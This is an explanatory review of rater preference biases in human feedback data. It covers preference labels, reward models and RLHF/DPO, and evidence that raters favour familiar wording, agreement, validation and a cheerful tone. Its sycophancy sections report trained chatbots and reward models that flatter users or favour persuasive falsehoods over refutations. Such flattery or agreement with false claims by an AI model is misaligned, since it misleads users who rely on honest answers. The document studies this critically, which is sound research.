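# Rater preference biases in human feedback data: familiarity, pleasantness and the penalty on silence or brevity

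## What does a preference label record, and how does it train a model?

Human preference data record people's judgements of answers written by language models. These people, called raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users, and they usually read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Companies that build chat models train them partly on these records. A rater preference bias is a tendency to favour a feature of an answer, such as familiar wording, a pleasant tone or length, by more than it adds to the answer's quality. It can also be a penalty on answers that are short, that hedge or that decline to reply. Because the model learns from the raters' choices, a bias that is barely visible in any single judgement may become a habit in the finished chatbot.

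A chat model starts as a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text. Developers next train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. The classic method for the last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Labs have since added other signals, such as automatic checks on mathematics and code, and judgements by other AI models. Human labels remain useful where no automatic check exists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist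 annotators.

### The label

Nathan Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. One answer is the single word "Paris". The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks the longer answer, and that pick is the label. Together with the prompt and the two texts, it makes a preference pair, with the longer answer marked "chosen" and the shorter one "rejected".

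The pair does not record the rater's reason. The rater may have wanted the date, found the one-word reply curt, or taken more text as a sign of more effort. Researchers often collect more information than this and then discard it. In *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison and could mark each claim in both answers for support and relevance before giving a five-step verdict on overall usefulness. The training used only the verdict, and merged "much better" with "better". At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recorded how strongly each crowdworker preferred an answer, dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. A label is also purely relative, so one answer becomes the chosen one even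 if every answer on the screen is wrong, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*.

Raters often disagree. The labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and raters chose independently, this rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 on each pair. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. Using more raters per pair reduces the noise. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three closest together, and excluded pairs on which even those three diverged widely. But averaging cancels only the differences between raters, so a preference they all share remains and appears in the data as good agreement.

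### The reward model

Labels cover only answers that somebody has read. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, links those numbers to the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

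P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding ten to both changes nothing. Solving for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

which is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose 57% of raters prefer the longer answer about Paris. The odds are then 0.57 to 0.43, and the gap is ln(0.57/0.43), about 0.28. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 73% preference a gap of about 1, and a 90% preference about 2.2. Chatbot leaderboards often use the Elo scale from chess, on which, by Bai and colleagues' conversion, one unit of score is worth about 174 points. A 57% preference comes to 49 points.

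The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer for the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its loss on each pair as

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Each training step that reduces this loss raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. The change is large when the network scores the two in the wrong order, and small when it already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. If 57 out of 100 raters pick the long answer in the Paris pair, the changes in the two directions balance when the long answer scores 0.28 higher than the other.

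Most pairs get one label or a handful, so the network has to rely on features that recur across thousands of pairs. These include accuracy, tone, layout and length. Lambert stresses that they all end up in the same number, along with the annotator's psychology and whatever the interface encouraged. Bai and colleagues compared score gaps with choices that the network had not trained on. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the gaps predicted the raters' choices at very nearly the rate in the formula. This is good evidence that the network predicts raters, but weaker evidence that its scores track the quality of answers, because a network that predicts raters well will also reproduce their biases.

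### The policy

The policy is the language model that writes the answers. During RLHF it receives unlabelled prompts and writes an answer to each. The reward model scores each answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. No one needs to read the prompts or answers. The original Paris pair affects the policy only through the reward model, which now scores longer answers slightly higher.

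Developers do not let the policy chase the score without limit. With x for the prompt, y for the answer, π for the policy and π₀ for the model it started from, the objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like that in its training data, and without a penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

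This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any given prompt, the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). This is largest when π = π*, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The ideal policy is therefore the starting model reweighted by exp(reward/β). Two answers with equal scores keep the relative frequency they had before training. If their scores differ, the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by exp(gap/β), so a small β magnifies a small gap.

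Real training only approaches this optimum. Nakano and colleagues set β to 0.02 but also stopped their runs early. Their best system used no reinforcement learning. It generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, so a reward model's preferences can shape what users see without any update to the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss, which has the same Bradley–Terry form, raises the policy's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model's probabilities.

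### Five datasets

Several collections of human judgements recur in research on rater bias. They differ in who judged and in what the judges had to decide.

- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data from Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, most of them on the former, chatted with a model and at each turn picked the "more helpful and honest" of two answers, largely by their own idea of helpfulness. In a separate set they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.
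- The WebGPT comparisons are about 21,500 judgements by 56 contractors, most of them graduates. They compared answers with references, mainly to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and decided which was more useful overall.
- HelpSteer, from NVIDIA, is the work of about 200 annotators in the United States. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had them score each answer by itself, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Any pairs in this dataset are therefore pairs that researchers put together afterwards.
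- PRISM comes from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, on the survey platform Prolific. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked them to talk to several models at once and rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidance on what makes an answer good.
- Chatbot Arena, which now goes by the name Arena, is a public website where users write their own prompts and vote on the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of the site, put the total at over 3 million votes by 2025.

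The wording of the task can produce what looks like a rater bias. WebGPT's contractors had a ranked list of criteria that put additional helpful information third and the amount of irrelevant information last, so a lean towards longer answers in that dataset may partly reflect the instructions. Arena's voters have no such list. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, thought a consistent grading rubric would be too hard to set for so many people, so they let users choose. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), voters can pick A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. This prevents people from voting by a model's reputation, but they can still prefer an answer for any other reason.

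### Measuring a bias

A bias, in the sense that matters here, is the effect of a feature on the choice when the answer's quality is held fixed. In Bradley–Terry terms:

log-odds of choosing A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (feature of A − feature of B)

The feature might be length, warmth or the number of hedges, and b is the bias. If b is zero, raters may still choose long answers most of the time if those answers are better. A nonzero b means that the feature affects the choice apart from quality, which may or may not be a mistake. The same equation can describe raters or a reward model, and b may differ between them. Quality is the difficult term because nobody observes it directly. Researchers have three ways to deal with this.

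The easiest way to look for a length bias is to check existing data for correlations. The correlation between an answer's verbosity and helpfulness scores was 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in its successor. *HelpSteer2* (2024) takes the drop to mean that verbosity influenced the annotators less. That may be right, but the answers had also changed: the average verbosity score rose from 1.53 to 2.00, as mostly terse replies gave way to a mixture of short and long ones. The correlation depends on the answers as much as on the raters. Raters who don't care about length will still prefer the longer answers in a dataset if those also contain more of what the user asked for, and a real preference for length may not show up at all if the longer answers mostly ramble.

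Matching answers on a quality rating solves part of this problem. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, each pair responding to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and tested whether the answer in more familiar wording tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Correctness in HelpSteer covers factual accuracy and completeness, but matched answers can still differ in coherence, which is rated separately and correlates with helpfulness at 0.63. Wang and colleagues measured coherence automatically by how predictable the text was to a base model, which is close to how Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity. Some of the apparent preference for familiar wording could therefore be a preference for clear writing. Matching can also underestimate the bias. Under HelpSteer's guidelines, raters score correctness and helpfulness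 in the same task, so a rater who likes smooth prose may raise both scores.

The most direct design is an experiment with counterfactual pairs. A researcher rewrites one answer so that the two versions differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, and shows both to new raters. The versions are equal in quality by construction, so the quality term drops out. If 57% of raters choose the version with the feature, the feature's effect is 0.28. Bai and colleagues ran a test of this kind with sentences about 76 occupations that differed only in a gendered word, but they compared their reward models' scores, so the result does not show how people would have chosen.

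Counterfactual pairs are hard to construct because changing one feature of prose usually changes others. Lengthening an answer adds either information, which changes its quality, or padding, which makes it worse. A warmer version may also be vaguer. Nakano and colleagues had a related difficulty when comparing WebGPT's answers with Reddit users' answers. They removed the citations and hired new contractors, but conceded that the remaining differences in style made the comparison less blind. Rewritten pairs can also be unlike anything in the training data. When two texts are identical except for one added compliment, the compliment stands out, and raters may react to it more strongly or more suspiciously than they would in an ordinary comparison. It is sometimes easier to limit variation in a feature when the answers are generated. Kirk and colleagues instructed PRISM's models to keep every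 answer within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings, which makes the dataset cleaner for studying other preferences but of little use for studying length.

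## Do raters prefer familiar wording?

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to make people like it more, even if it brings no reward and teaches them nothing. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to raters, hypothesising that when two answers are equally good, raters tend to choose the one with more conventional wording. They call this tendency typicality bias. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they describe it as "a fundamental, pervasive data-level driver" of mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers after training.

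### Exposure and ease

Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposite words and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the favoured word was also the more common one in print. People may simply write more about good things, so he also ran experiments. He told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words, showed them invented "Turkish" words up to 25 times each, and then had them guess whether each word meant something good or bad. All 12 words got better ratings from the people who had seen them five times or more. The sound of the words could not explain this, because different people saw a given word different numbers of times. The effect also appeared for 11 of 12 Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and for 9 of 12 photographs of men's faces.

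The ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the first few exposures had the largest effect. When other researchers repeated the procedure with real English words, they found no effect. This did not surprise Zajonc, because ten more exposures add almost nothing to the thousands a reader has already had. Chatbot answers consist mostly of familiar words. If familiarity sways raters, it must be familiarity built up over years of reading, such as that of a stock phrase compared with a phrase they have never seen.

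A later theory explains the effect and extends it to things people see only once. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) argue that people like whatever their minds take in easily. This ease, called "processing fluency", feels mildly good, and people mistake the feeling for a response to the thing itself. In one of their experiments, people looked at slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by a faint outline shown too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the object, people recognised the picture faster and liked it more.

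Text that is easy to process also seems more truthful and of higher quality, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, including a 2009 paper by Alter and Oppenheimer. This is a more plausible source of rater bias than liking alone, because developers usually ask paid raters to judge accuracy and helpfulness.

But the effect of ease has limits. In a study that Reber and colleagues describe, people preferred high-contrast circles when they saw them briefly, but not when they had ten seconds to look. People discounted the pleasant feeling if an experimenter had told them that background music might be affecting their mood. In another study, liking rose over the first nine exposures, but had fallen by the 27th if the repetition was obvious. Novices preferred the most typical chord progressions, but experts did not. *The Malleable Meaning of Subjective Ease* reports two experiments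 that reversed the usual effect of ease by changing the value people attached to it.

Most of these experiments used pictures, patterns, syllables or tunes, so they are a weak guide to how people judge several paragraphs of advice. If the results do carry over to rating text, they suggest a stronger bias in a hurried Arena vote than in a WebGPT comparison that took ten minutes, and perhaps none in a professional comedian rating a joke they have heard before.

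According to *Relative Processing Fluency*, a review of this research, people respond less to how easy something is to process than to whether it is easier than they expected or than what came before. Raters who see two answers side by side can make that kind of comparison. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer separately, so the main test of typicality bias may understate its size in ordinary preference pairs.

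### The HelpSteer estimate

Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of three terms:

reward = u + α × ln p + ε

Here u is the real usefulness of an answer to its prompt, and p is the probability that a base model assigns to that answer. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. This leaves the bias equation from the previous section, with log-probability as the feature and α as the size of the bias. If α is above zero, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

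To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used the 6,874 HelpSteer pairs of answers matched on correctness, their stand-in for usefulness. They tested how well the difference in average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of 0.07. Chance is very unlikely to explain estimates that far from zero. But both estimates use the same answers and the same raters' scores, so the second checks the measure of typicality but doesn't replicate the finding with new people.

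An α of 0.57 means that raters favour an answer 64% of the time if its tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as those of the other answer. Most HelpSteer pairs differ by less than this. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference, for the matched pairs and for a second analysis that used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness.

| Pairs | Base model | α | Odds multiplied by | Chance of winning an otherwise even match |
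|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 1.42 | 59% |
| Equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 60% |
| All, adjusted | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 1.80 | 64% |
| All, adjusted | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 1.83 | 65% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the result for matched pairs as an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points in the chance of winning. That is the gain from moving an answer from one standard deviation below its rival to one above. An answer that starts level with its rival and moves up one standard deviation gains about nine points. In the full set, α is smaller but the odds multiplier is larger, because the answers in those pairs differ about twice as much in probability.

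The regression also departs from the equation by using each answer's average log-probability per token instead of its total. Suppose two answers of 200 tokens differ by 0.1 in average log-probability. An α of 0.57 applied to that average gives the more typical answer a 51.4% chance of winning. If the same α were applied to the total, where the difference is 20, the more typical answer would win almost every time, which is clearly not how raters behave. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that α is positive in this dataset, but its value can't be used directly in Zhang and colleagues' formula for how far training sharpens a model's tendencies.

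They also ran a simpler test on four datasets other than HelpSteer. They drew 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often the chosen answer was also the more probable one under each of five smaller base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The margin of error at that sample size is about two points, so the lowest rate is compatible with no preference.

Only two of the four datasets, HelpSteer2 and OpenAI's TL;DR data, contain purely human judgements. The rates were between 56% and 61% in HelpSteer2 and between 52% and 56% in the TL;DR data, where people compared summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and those in Skywork Preference come from a mixture of sources. Wataoka and colleagues found that language models acting as judges give predictable text higher scores than people do (cited in Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026, *Is the Judge Its Twin?*), so model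 labels are a poor substitute for human judgements here.

None of these four comparisons controls for answer quality. If good answers are on average more probable than bad ones, the rates would exceed 50% even with unbiased raters. The rates also tended to be higher with larger base models, which is consistent with a typicality bias but also with a quality difference, since larger models are better at predicting what a competent answer contains.

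### What else makes an answer probable?

HelpSteer is the stronger test because it controls for one aspect of quality. The most obvious aspect it leaves uncontrolled is clarity, and Zhang and colleagues could have matched on the coherence scores too. Coherence and probability overlap heavily. When Wang and colleagues chose a base model to measure coherence, they checked that it could tell real passages from shuffled ones by probability alone, and it was right on 98.5% of Reddit texts and 99.7% of legal ones. A disordered answer therefore gets a low probability, and a rater who marks it down is right to do so.

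Two answers with the same correctness score may still differ in how correct they are, because the scale has only five steps. If the slightly more correct answer tends to be the more probable one, the regression will attribute some of the effect of correctness to typicality.

The probability in the equation also depends on the prompt. Many of HelpSteer's tasks involve summarising, rewriting or extracting information from a passage, and the average prompt is about 2,500 characters long. A base model that has processed the passage will give a high probability to an answer that repeats names and figures from it. Those details may be new to the rater, who rewards the answer for being faithful to the source. This makes the dataset a poor match for jokes and stories, where typicality bias would do the most harm because many answers are equally good.

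Length may contribute as well. The first tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, and they lower the average log-probability less in a longer text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored short stories written by language models, one that consisted of the word "Silence" scored as extremely unpredictable until they put the writing prompt in front of each story. Zhang and colleagues also condition on the prompt, which should remove the largest distortions. Still, *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that average log-probability tends to rise with length in chains of reasoning that models wrote for training data, although differences in the length of individual steps could hide the trend there. HelpSteer's raters gave slightly higher helpfulness scores to more verbose answers. If those answers also had a higher average probability, some of α is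 a length effect. Zhang and colleagues' regression has no term for length, whereas Nik Khah and Bahreini included one when they tested model judges.

Using a single α assumes that a given increase in probability always makes an answer better by the same amount. But Nik Khah and Bahreini note from earlier work that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range. Very improbable text is often garbled, and very probable text is often repetitive. So even after a perfect adjustment for quality and length, a positive α could come entirely from raters who reject strange answers but have no particular fondness for clichés. This matters for the mode collapse argument, which depends on raters choosing a conventional joke over a fresh one that is just as funny.

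The remaining doubt is whether the base model is a good stand-in for a human reader. Psycholinguists have long used a word's surprisal, its negative log-probability, to predict reading time, often successfully. *When Context Misleads* (2026) compared surprisal with people's eye movements in texts built around the word "again", which presupposes an earlier event, and found it a reliable proxy for difficulty. But *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that the inner layers of a modern large model can predict reading time better than the final layer. Zhang and colleagues' equation uses probabilities from the final layer.

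*Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026), a study of administrative documents, points out that some texts are highly predictable to a language model but incomprehensible to people. A base model has been trained on far more official boilerplate than any rater has read. Its probabilities reflect what is common in its training text, which is not quite the same as what a particular person finds familiar or easy.

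HelpSteer's raters favoured more probable answers, and correctness scores alone do not explain this preference. It is still unclear how much of it is a bias towards familiar wording. An experiment that varies the wording but keeps the content fixed would be more informative.

### The words that chatbots overuse

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a closely related experiment to find out why chat models overuse certain words. They suspected that raters slightly prefer text that contains those words.

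The researchers first looked for words that Llama 3.2, a small model, used more often after Meta trained it on instructions and preferences. They cut about 10,000 abstracts of medical papers from 2020 in half, then had the base model and the further-trained Instruct version continue each first half. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

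Juzek and Ward then needed pairs of texts that differed in how often they used these words. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded any abstract outside 90 to 110 words, and any containing one of the 21 most notorious "AI words", such as "delve", because readers had already begun to react against those. They scored the remaining texts by how many favoured words each contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen most. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring text with the lowest. They kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score, making sure the two texts in each pair were similar in length.

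Juzek and Ward recruited 400 raters through Prolific in Global South countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators there. Of these raters, 90% were in Africa. Each saw 20 of the pairs and chose the version they preferred overall. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 raters who failed the attention checks and another 29 who rushed or did not finish enough of the task, which left 4,039 choices.

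The version with more of the favoured words won 52.4% of the time, a gap of about 0.10 on the Bradley–Terry scale. These pairs were chosen for their unusually large differences in vocabulary, so the effect is presumably smaller in ordinary pairs.

The effect is less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between pairs and between people. It gives the same estimate of 52.4%, which they report as highly significant, but the test statistic compares that estimate with zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so a new set of abstracts could easily show no preference.

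The average combines a 46.6% win rate for high-scoring versions that contained "nuanced" with a 54.5% win rate for the other high-scoring versions. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference after the fact and treat it with caution. They suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" had come to do. If so, raters' reactions to a word can turn from mildly positive to negative once they start to notice it, as with obvious repetition in mere-exposure research.

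Another weakness of the design is that the two texts in a pair were separate abstracts written from the same keywords, not one abstract with a few words swapped. They may therefore also have differed in sentence structure or emphasis, though Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and found no clear pattern.

Even if the preference is real, it is doubtful that it is a preference for familiar wording, because Juzek and Ward selected the words for being rare in the base model's output. Nearly all of them were also rarer in the second halves of the real abstracts than in the Instruct model's versions. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, a text full of such words should tend to be less typical, and a positive α would count against that text. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since a whole text can be probable despite a few unusual words, but the experiment does not confirm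 typicality bias.

The words could be familiar in some other sense. Follow-up work has not supported some commentators' suggestion that the words are more common in the English of the countries where annotators live. Most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, and the participants were young, with an average age of 30. By 2025 many people had also read a lot of chatbot prose, which would make its vocabulary familiar to them regardless of the probabilities a base model assigns to it.

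Juzek and Ward offer another explanation that has little to do with familiarity. They suggest that people who skim an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Someone with no medical training comparing two abstracts about the same trial might take "underscore" as a sign that the writer is a competent scientist. They would then be rewarding the word for sounding slightly unusual.

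## Do raters prefer pleasant and agreeable answers?

Raters may like one feature of a pleasant or agreeable answer and dislike another. Suppose a user pastes a poem into a chatbot and writes that it is ready to send to a magazine. The chatbot can agree, praise the imagery, reply in a cheerful tone, or write as if it were a person, for example by mentioning that the last line gave it goosebumps. Agreement, praise, warmth and a human-like manner don't always occur together, though people tend to call them all sycophancy. "I know how much work went into this, and I'm sorry, but the second half isn't there yet" expresses disagreement warmly, while "Correct" expresses agreement without warmth.

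Agreement is the hardest of the four to study, because users are often right. A rater who keeps choosing the answer that agrees with the user may be choosing it because it is accurate.

### Agreement with the user

The claim that raters reward sycophancy largely goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Other researchers had suspected it, but the team, most of them at Anthropic, looked for it in the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and described each pair by 23 features, such as how truthful, friendly or concise the answers were. For each feature, GPT-4 decided which answer had more of it, or that the two were level. Sharma and colleagues then fitted the bias equation from the first section with 23 features instead of one:

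log-odds of choosing A over B = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Here φ is GPT-4's judgment of which response has more of a feature (+1 for A, −1 for B, 0 if they are equal), and α is the effect of that feature with the other 22 held fixed. The equation correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features capture most of what a large network could learn from these labels.

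Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of whether an answer was chosen. Truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points (from 50% to 56%, or 0.24 on the Bradley–Terry scale). When the researchers repeated the analysis with parts of the data removed, and again with single features removed, belief matching stayed near the top each time, although an authoritative manner sometimes ranked higher.

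This controls for quality better than most studies do, since the features include accuracy, relevance and informativeness. But if GPT-4 misses that one answer is more accurate, the regression may attribute the preference for that answer to agreement. The agreement feature is also broader than its name suggests, because GPT-4 had to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A vegetarian recipe would count if the user had asked for one.

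Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty using Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true. "Climate change is a hoax" was in the easiest group, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" in the hardest. For each one they had a model write a persuasive paragraph in favour of the misconception and another refuting it. They also wrote some curt denials themselves, such as "I don't think that's right."

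The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic paragraphs above curt denials 95% of the time. The denials were single short sentences that explained nothing, while the sycophantic paragraphs were polished, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. Sycophantic paragraphs usually scored below full refutations, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time.

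Five crowdworkers judged each pair, seeing only the two full paragraphs. They tended to prefer the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had not voiced the misconception themselves and were told not to look anything up, so those who chose the false paragraph had probably been persuaded by it rather than pleased to be agreed with. The comparison was also uneven, because the sycophantic paragraph was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model, while the researchers describe no such selection for the refutations. The experiment is good evidence that raters miss well-argued falsehoods in fields they don't know, but weak evidence that they like being agreed with.

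The effect on a model's answers was mixed too. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. They fell further when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before scoring it. So this reward model sometimes favoured agreement over truth, but not consistently. It was also trained partly on judgements by AI models, so its scores don't reflect human preferences alone.

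*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger re-examination by a team at Meta, separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. The team took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made a claim. Community Alignment's makers designed it to study differences in values, and it has annotators in five countries choose among four answers. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On the narrower question of whether an answer agreed when it should not have, the model matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

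The table shows how often the chosen answer was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. The gap is the first figure minus the third, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
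| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The first two figures are slightly above the maximum of 56% implied by Sharma and colleagues' regression, as expected from counts that don't adjust for answer quality.

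Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that annotators teach models to flatter, because the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF roughly fits this pattern, but Arena fits it less well. Arena's largest gap in the table is for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Its overall gap also doubles from about 8 points for low-stakes claims to 16 for high-stakes ones, whereas the gap in HH-RLHF shrinks from 12.5 points to 2.9.

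One possible reason is that Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister, and who was in the wrong, has a reason to dislike an honest answer. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also wrote their own messages, but they were paid to, and presumably many made up the problems they described. This is only a guess, because the datasets also differ in other ways, such as which models wrote the answers. The small negative figure for Community Alignment may also be unreliable, because the researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group that small would have a margin of error of about ten points.

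Even if raters prefer agreement only when the user is right, a reward model may learn to favor it when the user is wrong. If users are right in most of the pairs, the model can lower its loss by scoring agreement higher in general.

### Praise and comfort

There is much less evidence about praise. None of Sharma and colleagues' features concerned compliments. They did find that chatbots gave more favourable feedback on a poem or argument if the user claimed to have written it or to like it, but this finding is about trained models and doesn't show that raters preferred such feedback.

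The closest evidence in the preference data comes from claims that users make about themselves and their own work. When a claim about the user's actions or work was valid, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 15 points in HH-RLHF and 12 in Arena. When nobody could verify the claim, the gaps were 9 and 8 points. In Community Alignment, raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 8 points when users made unsupported claims about what sort of person they were. These figures are only a rough guide to how raters respond to praise, because an answer can endorse a claim about someone's work without praising it. A more direct test would add a compliment to one of two identical answers and show both to the person who wrote the prompt.

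Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested comfort more directly in *Social Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much, and their test, ELEPHANT, scores several ways of doing so. They found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets, two-thirds of them in PRISM, and had GPT-4o score the preferred and rejected answers.

Preferred answers contained more emotional validation, such as telling an anxious user that the feeling is understandable, and more indirect language, which offers suggestions instead of instructions. But these answers were no more likely to accept a questionable premise in the user's question, or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it. On this evidence, people who ask for advice like a gentle delivery but don't especially want to hear that they are right. A sample of this size could easily miss a difference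 of two or three points, though, and GPT-4 supplied the labels for 99 of the requests.

A single score for sycophancy can obscure this distinction. The abstract of the paper's published version, *ELEPHANT*, says that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, argues that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy. Deliberately cold replies written for FIGS did well on ELEPHANT, but most failed the part of the FIGS test that checks whether a reply appropriately acknowledges the user's feelings. A rater who prefers a reply that says "that sounds exhausting" to one with no acknowledgement is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

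### A cheerful tone

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by Arena (then called LMArena), is the largest analysis of tone. Arena used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and instructed it to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation. Arena then compared how often replies in one tone beat replies in another.

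| Winning tone | Losing tone | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very positive | Positive | 55% |
| Positive | Neutral | 59% |
| Neutral | Negative | 64% |
| Very negative | Negative | 65% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |

Very negative answers did well probably because, as Arena suggests, some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and are disappointed if it holds back. It is more surprising that neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative.

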